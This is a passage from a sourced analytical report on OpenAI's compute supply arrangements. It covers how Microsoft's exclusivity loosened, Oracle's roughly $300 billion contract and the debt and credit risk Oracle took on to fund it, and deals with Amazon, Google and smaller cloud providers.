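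In June 2024, seven months before Stargate, Oracle (2024) announced that it would work with Microsoft and OpenAI to provide "additional capacity for OpenAI". Microsoft's exclusivity remained formally intact because the Oracle capacity was an extension of Azure. OpenAI also said that it would keep doing pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its frontier models on the supercomputers it had built with Microsoft. The Decoder reported at the time that OpenAI would use Oracle's machines to run finished models and for "other needs". Microsoft probably did not have enough capacity itself, since it was bringing a competitor's data centres into its own service.

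By the autumn of 2024, OpenAI's leaders were complaining that Microsoft wasn't supplying servers fast enough, according to an October report by The Information that the FTC staff cite.

Three months before the White House announcement, Microsoft and OpenAI were discussing the right of first refusal and the permission to build extra capacity with the CMA, whose footnotes on these terms cite submissions the companies made on 15 and 17 October 2024. On 13 January 2025, eight days before the announcement, Microsoft told the CMA that it was "no longer OpenAI's exclusive compute supplier in practice". The CMA attributes the changes to OpenAI's demand for compute and writes that Microsoft's permission "enabled OpenAI to pursue" Stargate.

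These dates do not rule out an influence from Stargate. The partners may have been planning the venture in October 2024, since construction at Abilene had begun that spring. Microsoft's permission was mainly for research and training, as one would expect if OpenAI already had a large training site in mind. Even so, the plan for Stargate would have been a response to the same shortage. Microsoft's exclusivity continued to shrink after the joint venture had stalled, which also suggests that the shortage was the underlying cause.

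It is harder to say whether Microsoft could not build fast enough or did not want to, because outsiders would see the same shortage in either case. Asked about Stargate's funding the next morning, Nadella replied, "I'm good for my $80 billion", referring to Microsoft's capital budget for the fiscal year. That budget had to cover all of Microsoft's customers, and it was smaller than Stargate's first $100 billion, which was for OpenAI alone. Microsoft might reasonably have decided to let others build some of the data centres and take the risk that OpenAI would fail to pay for them.

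Pressure from regulators may also have contributed. The CMA had been investigating the partnership since December 2023, and Microsoft had an interest in showing that OpenAI could buy compute elsewhere. OpenAI used the investigation to make its own case, first telling the CMA that Microsoft had no material influence over it, but in September 2024 describing Microsoft's position in five "critical inputs", which the CMA does not name in the published version. The investigation gave both companies a reason to loosen the terms, but no public document shows that they did so because of it. The compute shortage explains more, because it also accounts for the Oracle arrangement of June 2024, which did not reduce Microsoft's formal rights.

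### The $250 billion exchange

Microsoft gave up the right of first refusal after nine months, as part of a larger bargain over OpenAI's legal structure. OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm, which capped investors' returns, into a company with ordinary shares, and this gave Microsoft leverage. In 2024 OpenAI had told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use its position in the restructuring to increase its influence. The regulator redacted the specific right involved, but described it as a type of financial investor protection.

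Under the agreement of 28 October 2025, Microsoft supported the restructuring and received a stake of roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion, according to OpenAI (2025). It also obtained rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any models developed after AGI. OpenAI could no longer end Microsoft's exclusive rights simply by declaring that it had reached AGI, because an independent panel would have to confirm the claim. Microsoft also gained permission to pursue AGI alone or with other companies.

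OpenAI announced the $250 billion Azure purchase and the end of Microsoft's right of first refusal in the same sentence. The companies negotiated many terms together, so the $250 billion shouldn't be treated as the price of the right. The right was also probably worth little to Microsoft by then, because it couldn't match a competing offer without spare capacity.

A purchase commitment is worth more to such a supplier because it brings in revenue whatever rivals offer, and the supplier can borrow or build on the strength of it. It also uses up money that OpenAI might have spent elsewhere. By early 2026, OpenAI's commitments made up 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, or about $281 billion, by Foley's account. Microsoft had lost its say over which other companies supplied OpenAI, but had secured a very large part of OpenAI's future spending. 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte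 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) reports that Microsoft's agreements with OpenAI brought in $10 billion in a single quarter.

### The dispute over the Amazon deal

After October 2025, OpenAI could rent compute from anyone, but most of its business with software developers still had to run on Azure. The Azure requirement became a problem in February 2026, when OpenAI made Amazon the exclusive outside cloud distributor of Frontier, its platform for building and managing AI agents.

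Under the October terms, any API product that OpenAI developed with another company had to run on Azure, while a product that did not use the API could run on any cloud. An agent platform is hard to classify under this rule. Customers may see it as a finished product, but its agents call OpenAI's models repeatedly, much as an outside developer's software does through the API.

Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement on the day of the Amazon announcement that nothing in the new deal changed the October terms, and that Microsoft remained the exclusive cloud provider for "stateless" APIs. A stateless request contains everything the model needs to answer it, so the system does not have to remember earlier requests. They said any such request arising from the work with Amazon would run on Azure, as would Frontier.

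That position protected Microsoft's revenue but left Amazon distributing a product that ran on a competitor's cloud. It was also worded more narrowly than the October announcement, which referred to API exclusivity in general and did not use the word "stateless". Agents that work on long tasks need a system that keeps track of what they have done, so the narrower wording left room for Amazon to host that part of the work. The companies did not explain which work counted as stateless.

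Microsoft publicly welcomed the collaboration. According to Foley, it also "made some noises about disputing" the deal, but it took no legal action. A lawsuit would have been awkward because Microsoft owned about a quarter of OpenAI and was counting on hundreds of billions of dollars in orders from it.

The agreement of 27 April 2026 settled the dispute by removing the restriction. OpenAI (2026) announced that it could now serve all its products to customers through any cloud. In Foley's view, Microsoft was officially approving what was already happening with Amazon and Google. The new terms came two months after the Amazon deal, which suggests that the dispute hastened the change, though the companies said only that it would simplify the partnership and give both sides flexibility.

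OpenAI's products will still come to Azure first, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities. FTC staff had found a similar arrangement in at least one of the partnerships they studied, which they did not name. The developer in that arrangement could not release a new model before offering it on its partner's cloud. Microsoft and OpenAI have not announced how long Azure's head start lasts. A few days would matter little to most business customers, but several months could decide which cloud they choose.

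Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depend on whether anyone has achieved AGI. David Berry, an analyst at Foley's firm, Directions on Microsoft, thought Microsoft was reducing its exposure to OpenAI while working more with Anthropic. On that view, exclusivity had become less valuable to Microsoft too, because it wanted to offer its customers a choice of models.

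### What remains secret

The companies announced that they had capped OpenAI's payments to Microsoft but did not announce the amount. The Information reported a cap of $38 billion, citing one person with knowledge of the arrangement, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* (2026). The Standard noted that Reuters could not immediately verify the figure. The Information calculated that the payments could have reached $135 billion by 2030 without the cap.

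The percentage is also unofficial. CNBC's source put it at 20%, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that it applies to sales of products such as ChatGPT subscriptions. If both numbers are right, OpenAI will reach the cap after $190 billion in qualifying sales. Analysts expect that around 2028, according to PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI would reach the cap sooner if payments made before April 2026 count towards it, but it is unclear whether they do.

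The cap affects how much Microsoft gains when OpenAI sells through a competitor. The companies wrote in their February statement that the revenue share had always covered OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers. If that still holds, Microsoft receives about $20 of every $100 that OpenAI earns through Amazon, without supplying any compute. Once OpenAI reaches the cap, Microsoft gains from these sales only through its shareholding, so it has more reason to want the customers on Azure.

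The companies also have not published the prices for the $250 billion purchase, how many years OpenAI has to spend the money, or what happens if it can't. So outsiders can't work out how much compute the commitment will buy or how much of OpenAI's budget it will take up each year. In January 2025, Microsoft allowed OpenAI to obtain some outside compute for training, but the CMA redacted the amount, so outsiders can't tell how much of the early Oracle capacity depended on that permission and how much on the right of first refusal.

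OpenAI may eventually have to disclose more. Fortune (2026) reported that it filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026. US rules generally require a company going public to file its most important contracts, but let it black out commercially sensitive terms.

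## Oracle's contract with OpenAI and who bears its risk

After Microsoft let OpenAI buy compute elsewhere, Oracle won a contract with OpenAI worth about $300 billion. Oracle must pay for most of the chips and buildings before OpenAI pays to use them, and it has borrowed so much for them that its credit rating has suffered. OpenAI has promised to pay but has taken on no debt.

### What OpenAI agreed to buy

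Oracle disclosed the contract on 30 June 2025, before anyone had named the customer. It told investors in a filing that one new cloud agreement would bring in more than $30 billion a year from fiscal 2028, which begins in June 2027. *Oracle, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, traced the agreement through Oracle's accounts. Three weeks after the filing, OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025) announced 4.5 gigawatts of capacity in addition to Abilene. *OpenAI Turns to Oracle for Compute* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI would pay $30 billion a year.

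By September, according to TechSpot, the Journal was reporting a contract worth $300 billion over five years, starting in 2027. OpenAI confirmed the rough total later that month, saying the partnership was worth more than $300 billion "over the next five years". That wording suggests a start in 2025, but the Journal's dates fit Oracle's filing better.

The contract averages $60 billion a year, or about $13 billion a year per gigawatt. The annual total is more than the $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend on compute from all suppliers in 2026. When the Journal reported the contract, OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion a year and had told investors not to expect a profit before 2029.

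The $30 billion and $60 billion figures could both be right if payments grow as data centres open, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $300B to Oracle in Risky Cloud Pact* describes. Neither company has published a schedule. For example, annual payments that started at $30 billion and rose by $15 billion each year would total $300 billion over five years, with $90 billion due in the fifth. After two years OpenAI would have paid only a quarter of the total, but Oracle would already have bought much of the equipment.

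OpenAI would pay about $67 billion per gigawatt over five years, which gives a rough idea of what Oracle might earn. At Epoch AI's flat rate, a gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion to build and equip, which would leave plenty for electricity, staff and interest. But press reports put the cost of Abilene's 824 megawatts at $55 billion, which is also $67 billion per gigawatt, and at that rate five years of payments would barely cover the capital. The buildings will last longer than five years, which helps Oracle. The companies have not specified whether the 4.5 gigawatts means IT power or facility power. If it means facility power, and the sites resemble Abilene, OpenAI would be paying about $95 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

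### How money moves through the Abilene site

Abilene, which is not part of the 4.5 gigawatts, shows where Oracle stands between OpenAI and the companies that finance the buildings. While a data centre is under construction, banks and investors pay the builders and chip makers. Once it is running, OpenAI pays Oracle, Oracle pays the landlords, and the landlords repay the banks.

| Who pays | Who receives | What the payment is for |
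|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan and the investors in the buildings | The company building the site for Crusoe, Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure | Construction: $15 billion, including $9.6 billion of JPMorgan loans |
| Buyers of Oracle's bonds and shares | Oracle | Part of Oracle's spending on all its data centres |
| Oracle | Nvidia | About 400,000 chips, for roughly $40 billion |
| OpenAI's customers and investors | OpenAI | Subscriptions, API use and new shares |
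| OpenAI | Oracle | Use of the chips, which Oracle runs as part of its cloud |
| Oracle | The owners of the buildings | Rent under a 15-year lease |
| The owners of the buildings | JPMorgan | Interest and repayment |

JPMorgan and the landlords depend directly on Oracle's rent, so they lose nothing if OpenAI misses a payment, as long as Oracle keeps paying. This is why lenders offered better terms when Oracle signed the lease. Oracle, however, has taken on long leases on the strength of a young company's promise to pay. If the leases for the 4.5 gigawatts also run for 15 years, they will outlast the OpenAI contract by a decade. Oracle warns in its annual report, which Cape Fear Advisors quote, that lease terms "typically do not align with the duration and pricing of customer contracts".

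Oracle began delivering Nvidia equipment to Abilene in June 2025, and OpenAI was running early training work there by September. In November 2026 Oracle said that OpenAI had trained its Astra-6 model at the almost finished campus. The next large campus, in Shackelford County, had all its permits, and Oracle expected to deliver racks of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips within weeks.

Oracle can probably still supply the 4.5 gigawatts without the Abilene expansion, whose land went to Microsoft. The remaining sites in the September 2025 plan total about 4.9 gigawatts, and Oracle has since added the Michigan site. Microsoft's move showed that a site OpenAI no longer wanted could find a strong new tenant, at least in the 2026 market.

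### The contract in Oracle's backlog

When a company signs a large contract, its backlog of undelivered orders can grow by hundreds of billions of dollars before the company has installed any chips or received any money.

Oracle reported a backlog of $455 billion at the end of August 2025, up 359% in a year. It had signed $317 billion of new contracts that quarter. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI signs $300 billion cloud contract with Oracle, according to WSJ*, most of the new contract value came from OpenAI. TechRepublic wrote that Oracle had disclosed OpenAI's share, but Cape Fear Advisors searched Oracle's filings and found no customer named in the backlog.

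Outside estimates are consistent with a contract of about $300 billion. In July 2026, the credit-rating agency S&P attributed about half of Oracle's $638 billion backlog, or $319 billion, to OpenAI. Dubitsky (2026), in *AI Patient Zero*, estimated OpenAI's share of a later $664 billion backlog at 45%, or about $299 billion.

Very little of the contract had become revenue by the end of Oracle's fiscal year in May 2026. Oracle reported that no customer accounted for 10% or more of its $67.4 billion revenue that year, so OpenAI must have contributed less than $6.74 billion, even though part of Abilene was already running. The contract averages $60 billion a year, which is about nine times that limit and nearly as much as Oracle's total revenue.

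### Borrowing to build the data centres

Oracle's older business could not pay for construction on this scale. Oracle's operations produced a record $32 billion of cash in fiscal 2026, but the company spent $55.7 billion on data centres and other capital goods, up from $21.2 billion the year before. Its free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capital spending, was minus $23.7 billion.

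Oracle covered the gap by raising $43 billion of debt and $5 billion of equity over the year, according to Oracle (2026). Its total borrowings rose from $92.6 billion to $129.5 billion. Oracle paid higher interest as it sold more bonds. Cape Fear Advisors compared two sales of forty-year bonds and found that the rate rose from 6.10% in September 2025 to 6.85% in February 2026. Some of the increase may reflect higher interest rates in general, but the filings do not separate that effect from Oracle's own credit risk.

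In June 2026 Oracle told investors that it would need about $40 billion more in the fiscal year that had just begun. It planned to raise half by gradually selling new shares on the stock market, and it completed those sales over the summer. ii's *Oracle spending plans make investors nervous* (2026) reported that Oracle planned capital spending of up to $95 billion, while analysts had expected about $72 billion.

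Customers were to pay for $20 billion to $25 billion of that spending in advance, leaving Oracle to fund about $70 billion. Under Oracle's newer contracts, customers often pay for the chips upfront or supply their own for Oracle to run. Prepaid and customer-supplied hardware came to $75 billion by June 2026. These arrangements reverse the usual credit risk, because the customer puts up money and has to trust Oracle to deliver. They accounted for most of the backlog Oracle added in its third and fourth fiscal quarters (December 2025 to May 2026), well after it signed with OpenAI.

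Customer prepayments had probably become a large source of cash for Oracle by the summer quarter, when its cash from operations, at $23 billion, exceeded its revenue of $19.3 billion (Oracle, 2026). Its free cash flow was still minus $5 billion.

### The credit rating and the shares

Oracle's shares fell 10% after it announced its spending plans in June. On 9 July S&P cut Oracle's credit rating from BBB to BBB-, one notch above "junk". The shares rose 2.7% that day, according to Bolsamania's *S&P deja a Oracle a un solo escalón del bono basura* (2026), so shareholders may have expected the downgrade.

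S&P downgraded Oracle because it had underestimated how much the company would spend and now expected a cash deficit of about $42 billion in fiscal 2027, nearly double its earlier forecast (Quirke, 2026, *Oracle Is One Step From Junk*). It also named OpenAI as a key credit risk. If OpenAI got into trouble, Oracle would be left with data centres it could not fill, according to 董's Chinese summary of the decision, *标普下调甲骨文债券评级，点名OpenAI为“信用风险”*. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could use some of their spare capacity for their own large computing needs. They also have much better ratings: AAA for Microsoft, AA+ for Google's parent Alphabet and AA for Amazon.

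S&P's downgrade left Oracle one notch above junk, and some funds are allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds. Another downgrade would force those funds to sell, and Oracle would probably have to pay more on new debt while it was still building. Stanciuc (2026), in *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade*, reported that Oracle's bonds were already trading at prices closer to those of junk debt. Koharki (2026), in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*, argued in September that even the lower rating was too generous.

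The cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default gives a rough measure of the worry. Dubitsky reports a price of around 300 basis points in mid-November 2026, up from under 60 a year earlier, which means that insuring $10 million of debt cost about $300,000 a year. A common approximation turns this price into a probability:

yearly chance of default ≈ price of insurance ÷ share of the debt lost in a default

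On the usual assumption that lenders would lose 60% of their money in a default, the implied probability of default is 3% ÷ 0.6, or about 5% a year, compared with less than 1% a year earlier. The true probability is probably lower, because sellers of insurance also charge for taking the risk. Dubitsky, who considers Oracle's rating six notches too high, sees the price as evidence of serious danger. The price at least shows that investors had become much more worried than the investment-grade rating suggests.

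### The October plan and the claim of full funding

At an investor day on 28 October 2026, Oracle said its capital spending would peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028. It expected free cash flow to turn positive in the second half of fiscal 2028 and reach at least $30 billion in fiscal 2029, and said it would fund its growth without borrowing from then on. Oracle's data centres would have more than 10 gigawatts of capacity by the end of fiscal 2028, according to *甲骨文，大涨10%* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社.

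Oracle also promised to raise no more than another $20 billion from investors through fiscal 2030, apart from refinancing old debt. This was the remaining half of the $40 billion it had announced in June, so only the limit was new. Oracle's shares closed almost 11% higher that day, because analysts had expected free cash flow to be negative even in fiscal 2029. The shares had previously fallen about 60% since the company's last investor event in October 2025.

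Oracle raised the money within a week. On 2 November it sold 86 million shares at $116 each and $10 billion of bonds at interest rates from 7% to 8.65%, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026). The lowest rate was higher than the 6.85% Oracle had agreed to pay on forty-year debt in February, even though the new bonds all mature within 20 years.

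The bond sale also departed from Oracle's forecast. In March, Oracle had repeated that it did not expect to sell bonds in 2026 beyond its February plan. In June, it said it expected to issue no further debt that year.

On 20 November Oracle announced that it had "secured all the funding we need to fulfill our contract with OpenAI". It added that any media reports to the contrary would be "incorrect and wrong", but did not identify any. Oracle posted the statement one minute after the US markets closed (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). Its shares rose by as much as 3.3% in after-hours trading.

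The statement does not mean that Oracle already has all the cash, because part of the plan is vendor financing, in which a supplier lends the buyer the price of the equipment or lets it pay later. Oracle said this financing was "in place" and did not depend on further talks with vendors, but named no vendors or amounts. The plan also relies on customers to prepay or supply hardware, and on Oracle's growing cash flow.

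Some of that cash flow has to come from OpenAI. Oracle expects to stop consuming cash in the second half of fiscal 2028, the year it expected the large contract to start bringing in more than $30 billion annually. So Oracle may well have enough money to build what OpenAI ordered, provided OpenAI pays as the capacity opens. Investors who fear that OpenAI will default learn little from the statement, because it is about Oracle's ability to deliver.

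### OpenAI's balance sheet

OpenAI's accounts look like those of a much smaller company. At the end of March 2026, it had no debt and less than $750 million of lease liabilities, and it had spent $46 million on capital goods that quarter, according to The Information's review of its financial statements, as summarised in *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026). Oracle's capital spending averaged almost $14 billion a quarter in fiscal 2026, about 300 times as much.

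OpenAI's accounts show such small liabilities because it rents computing capacity. A company that borrows to buy chips records the debt at once, but one that agrees to buy computing services generally records a liability only as it receives the services and owes money for them. Until then, the agreement is a purchase commitment that stays off the balance sheet. The Information put OpenAI's commitments of this kind at about $665 billion, mostly for compute. If that figure includes the full Oracle contract, Oracle accounts for about 45% of it.

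OpenAI avoids interest payments this way and doesn't have to sell old chips when better ones arrive. But it still has to get the money to pay its suppliers from customers or investors. According to 董, lenders struggled to value OpenAI because it is a private company, so SoftBank had to cut a planned loan secured on its OpenAI shares from $10 billion to $6 billion.

### If OpenAI pays late, pays less or leaves

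The companies have not published the terms that would decide who loses most, including whether OpenAI must pay for capacity it doesn't use and what it would owe for leaving early. But Oracle must pay its rent, interest and equipment bills whatever OpenAI does.

A delay in OpenAI's payments would hurt Oracle first, because the landlords and their banks would still receive their rent. At the contract's average rate, one quarter's payments come to $15 billion, which is more than Oracle raised from its November bond sale. Oracle could cover a short delay from its cash, which grew by $20.5 billion in fiscal 2026, but a long one would probably force it to break its promise not to raise more money. It would then be borrowing when investors had a new reason to doubt its main customer.

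OpenAI might instead ask for a lower price or less capacity. A cut of 20% in average payments would cost Oracle $12 billion a year, two-fifths of the free cash flow it hopes to have in fiscal 2029, if its costs stayed the same. Oracle could refuse and go to court, but it might prefer a smaller payment to an empty data centre. OpenAI is such a large customer that it could have some bargaining power over Oracle even if it couldn't pay.

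If OpenAI left altogether, Oracle's loss would depend on who else wanted the chips. Oracle could rent them to another AI developer, and while compute is scarce it might lose only a few months of income. But OpenAI would be most likely to fail when demand for AI was weak or investors had stopped financing it, and those conditions would lower rents everywhere. If Oracle could re-let all the capacity at only 60% of OpenAI's price, it would be short an average of $24 billion a year. The chips would lose value as newer ones arrived, while the leases on the buildings continued.

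Oracle could claim compensation from OpenAI, but OpenAI owns so little equipment that creditors would have few physical assets to seize. SB Energy has a guarantee from Nvidia to limit this kind of loss in Ohio, but Oracle has announced no comparable guarantee for its sites.

If OpenAI failed to pay Oracle, Oracle's shareholders would take the first losses, through a lower share price and perhaps the sale of still more shares. Its bondholders would lose money if Oracle could not pay them. Only then would JPMorgan and the owners of the Abilene buildings have to look for a new tenant, and the owners would take losses before JPMorgan did. Some lenders could lose money earlier if they sold their loans. Dubitsky reports that an $18 billion loan for Jupiter, Oracle's data-centre project in New Mexico, was trading at about 90 cents on the dollar, although Oracle had not disclosed any missed payments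 by OpenAI.

Nvidia has less at risk at Oracle's sites once Oracle has paid for the chips, unless it is one of the vendors that have lent Oracle money. If OpenAI stopped paying Oracle, it would lose access to the machines that train its models. It therefore has a strong reason to pay Oracle before other suppliers when money is short, at least for the sites already running.

### What Oracle gained and what it took on

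On a favourable reading, Oracle used the contract to become one of the largest AI cloud providers. Its quarterly cloud infrastructure revenue rose from $3.3 billion to $7.4 billion in the year to August 2026, though Oracle remained well behind the market leaders. In the last quarter of that year, it opened 850 megawatts of capacity and delivered more than 300,000 AI chips. Other customers have also signed up, and Oracle added $209 billion to its backlog in the year after booking the OpenAI contract. OpenAI's share of the backlog fell from about two-thirds to 45% as a result.

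The newer customers also seem to have accepted terms better for Oracle, since many of them pay for the chips themselves. Oracle's managers say profit margins on these contracts are at least as good as on earlier ones. Cape Fear Advisors point out that nobody outside the company can check this, because Oracle reports its AI data centres together with its highly profitable software. The margin of the combined business fell from 63% to 59% in fiscal 2026, as one would expect if the new data centres have lower margins than the software or aren't yet full.

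Critics say Oracle staked its credit on one customer. Dubitsky writes that "OpenAI is essentially renting Oracle's investment-grade rating". This is a fair description of Abilene, where Oracle's bondholders and shareholders took on a risk that lenders had been reluctant to accept from OpenAI directly.

The evidence for Oracle's growth is solid, since customers are already using the new capacity. It is too early to judge the risk, because the largest payments are not due until 2027 and beyond. Owning the chips has made Oracle's cloud business much larger, and for now Oracle can choose who rents whatever OpenAI has not reserved. But its freedom to direct that business is limited, because it has committed much of its future capacity to OpenAI and needs OpenAI to succeed in order to carry the debt.

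## Amazon, Google, neoclouds and chip makers as suppliers to OpenAI

Oracle holds the largest of OpenAI's compute contracts, but since early 2025 OpenAI has also made agreements with at least eight companies other than Microsoft, Oracle and SoftBank. Some rent ready-to-use computing capacity to OpenAI. Others design chips, which someone then has to pay for, house and run. Several have bought shares in OpenAI or promised it shares of their own, so supplier and customer have a stake in each other's success.

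### The agreements

| Supplier | Date | Size | Length | Chips | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | March 2025 | $11.9 billion, later up to $22.4 billion | Five years for the first contract | Nvidia | Signed; expanded in May and September 2025 |
| Google Cloud | May 2025 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Signed |
| Nvidia | September 2025 | 10 GW, with an investment of up to $100 billion | Not fixed | Nvidia, starting with Vera Rubin | Letter of intent; became a $30 billion share purchase in early 2026 |
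| AMD | October 2025 | 6 GW | Several chip generations | AMD, starting with the MI450 series | Signed |
| Broadcom | October 2025 | 10 GW | To the end of 2029 | OpenAI's own design | Term sheet |
| Amazon | November 2025 | $38 billion | Seven years | Nvidia GB200 and GB300 | Signed; expanded in February 2026 |
| Amazon | February 2026 | Another $100 billion, including about 2 GW | Eight years | Amazon Trainium3 and Trainium4 | Signed, as an expansion of the first contract |
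| Cerebras | January 2026 | 750 MW, more than $10 billion | To 2028 | Cerebras | Signed |
| TensorWave | November 2026 | 457 MW | Six years | AMD MI455X | Signed, under the AMD agreement |

A letter of intent or a term sheet records what two companies plan to agree, and usually neither has to buy or sell anything until they sign a full contract. The capacities in these deals also overlap. TensorWave's 457 megawatts count towards AMD's 6 gigawatts, and Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave run the data centres that hold most of the Nvidia chips OpenAI uses.

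### Amazon's two contracts

Amazon Web Services (AWS) is the world's largest cloud provider, but it could not supply OpenAI directly while Microsoft had exclusive rights. AWS and OpenAI had been in contact since at least May 2023, the date of a confidentiality agreement between them that GeekWire found. They signed their first cloud contract in November 2025, less than a week after Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal.

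That contract is an ordinary rental. Amazon buys hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips, and OpenAI pays $38 billion over seven years to use them. OpenAI could start using the chips immediately, and all the planned capacity was due by the end of 2026, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI, Amazon strike $38 billion deal for ChatGPT maker to use AWS*. The payments average $5.4 billion a year, less than a tenth of what OpenAI has promised to pay Oracle a year.

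The February 2026 expansion changed the relationship more, because it committed OpenAI to a different chip. OpenAI agreed to spend another $100 billion over eight years and to use about 2 gigawatts of Trainium, the AI chip that Amazon designs as a cheaper alternative to Nvidia's (OpenAI, 2026). If all the money went to Trainium, OpenAI would pay an average of $6.25 billion a year per gigawatt, a little under half the $13 billion in the Oracle contract. The comparison is rough because the $100 billion may also cover other services, and the price of each gigawatt in use could be higher, since the 2 gigawatts won't all be running for the full eight years.

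*The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that Amazon's Trainium3 chip delivers more performance per dollar than Nvidia's GB300 on InferenceX, a benchmark for running trained models. That result appeared about nine months after OpenAI signed with Amazon.

Amazon told investors that the 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity "begins ramping in 2027", when it also expects to start delivering Trainium4. The Nvidia capacity from the first contract is further along, but Amazon reports AWS's revenue as a single figure, which doesn't show how much it has delivered to OpenAI. In October 2026 Amazon (2026) listed OpenAI among the customers that had signed new AWS agreements, but didn't give the size of its agreement.

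### Amazon's $50 billion investment

On the day of the expansion, Amazon also agreed to buy $50 billion of OpenAI's shares. It was the largest part of a $110 billion funding round in which Nvidia and SoftBank each put in $30 billion. The round valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money.

Amazon committed to invest $15 billion in OpenAI by the end of March. Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) gives the terms for the other $35 billion. Amazon could buy these OpenAI shares at any time, but it had to buy all of them if OpenAI listed on a US stock market or met "specified milestones". The commitment would lapse at the end of 2028. Amazon redacted the milestones in the public version, but The Information reported that one of the conditions might be reaching artificial general intelligence.

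Amazon finished paying for its $50 billion investment in OpenAI long before the deadline. According to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, it invested $15 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $13.7 billion in the second and the last $21.3 billion in July. OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon gave no reason for the final payment. The second-quarter purchase was probably voluntary, because a milestone would have obliged Amazon to buy everything that remained within five business days. The July payment could have been voluntary or triggered by a milestone. The price per share was fixed, so by paying early Amazon gave up the chance to see how OpenAI did first.

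The investment also gave Amazon some influence over OpenAI, at least for a while, because Amazon's commitment to buy the remaining shares would have ended if the two companies' collaboration agreement had ended. Amazon has now paid, so it can no longer withhold the money. *Amazon deepens OpenAI ties with US$50B AWS expansion* (Lee, 2026) estimates Amazon's stake at about 5%, compared with Microsoft's roughly 27%.

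### Google, a supplier that is also a competitor

Google agreed in May 2025 to supply OpenAI with cloud computing, even though its Gemini models compete with OpenAI's and ChatGPT could take users from its search engine. The two companies had discussed a deal for months. OpenAI's arrangement with Microsoft had previously stopped them from signing one, according to a Reuters source in BusinessWorld's *OpenAI to tap Google in unprecedented cloud service deal despite AI rivalry*. Microsoft still had its right of first refusal when they reached the agreement.

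OpenAI bought general cloud capacity, and in July 2025 it added Google to its list of companies whose infrastructure supports ChatGPT. It needed more capacity, since Sam Altman had said that year that a shortage of compute had delayed several products. Neither OpenAI nor Google has published the size or price of their contract.

It is less clear that OpenAI wanted Google's own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). OpenAI told Reuters that summer that it was only testing some TPUs and had no plans to use them at scale, so most of what it first rented from Google was probably Nvidia hardware. By contrast, an executive at a Microsoft partner, quoted in CRN's *Google Cloud’s OpenAI Deal ‘A Win For TPU Chips,’ Microsoft Partner Says*, saw the Google contract as a success for TPUs.

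Google's decision to sell makes sense if OpenAI could have found the capacity elsewhere. In that case a refusal would cost Google a customer without slowing its competitor down. Put as a rule, Google gains from the sale if

profit on the contract > harm to Google's own products × chance that OpenAI could not get the capacity elsewhere

Suppose, hypothetically, that Google would make $1 billion on a contract and that the extra compute would let OpenAI take $5 billion of profit from Gemini and Google's search engine. Google should sell if the chance that OpenAI could not get the compute elsewhere is below 20%. In 2025 OpenAI could also turn to Oracle and CoreWeave, so that chance may well have been low. It rises when chips are scarce, which is also when OpenAI is most likely to ask Google. In a shortage, Google would also have to consider what its own researchers or other customers could do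 with the same machines.

According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Google wants to sell TPUs for use in other companies' data centres and believes it could capture up to 10% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue that way. Other AI developers are among the biggest buyers of chips, which gives Google a further reason to supply its competitors. It supplies Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

The main risk for Google is that it helps ChatGPT grow at the expense of Google's own products. The risk for OpenAI is that Google will put Gemini first if it runs short of capacity, which it has an obvious reason to do. A contract can protect the capacity OpenAI has already reserved, but it can't make Google offer more.

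### CoreWeave and the other neoclouds

CoreWeave was one of the first companies to supply OpenAI directly after Microsoft's exclusivity ended. The two companies signed a five-year contract for up to $11.9 billion in March 2025 and expanded it twice that year, to about $22.4 billion. CoreWeave also gave OpenAI $350 million of its own shares, whereas Amazon acquired a stake in OpenAI.

A neocloud has less money than a hyperscaler and usually no other large business to support it. It borrows against signed contracts, so a customer like OpenAI can determine whether it grows at all. OpenAI gets capacity it might otherwise have to wait for, but from a company less able to survive a delay or a missed payment.

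TensorWave, a Las Vegas company that uses only AMD chips and whose shareholders include AMD's investment arm, is a more extreme example. In November 2026 it agreed to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of capacity for six years (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*). The capacity is for OpenAI alone, with the first part due in the first half of 2027 and the rest by early 2028.

TensorWave raised $350 million in its latest funding round, in June. At Epoch AI's flat rate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, 457 megawatts would cost about $17 billion, roughly fifty times as much. TensorWave may not have to raise all of that itself, because other firms may own the buildings. Still, most of the money will have to come from lenders or partners willing to rely on OpenAI's promise to pay or on somebody else's guarantee.

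Cerebras resembles both a chip maker and a neocloud because it designs its own chips and runs them as a cloud service. The chips are unusually large and produce answers very quickly. In January 2026, Cerebras agreed to supply OpenAI with 750 megawatts of computing capacity in stages through 2028.

### Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom

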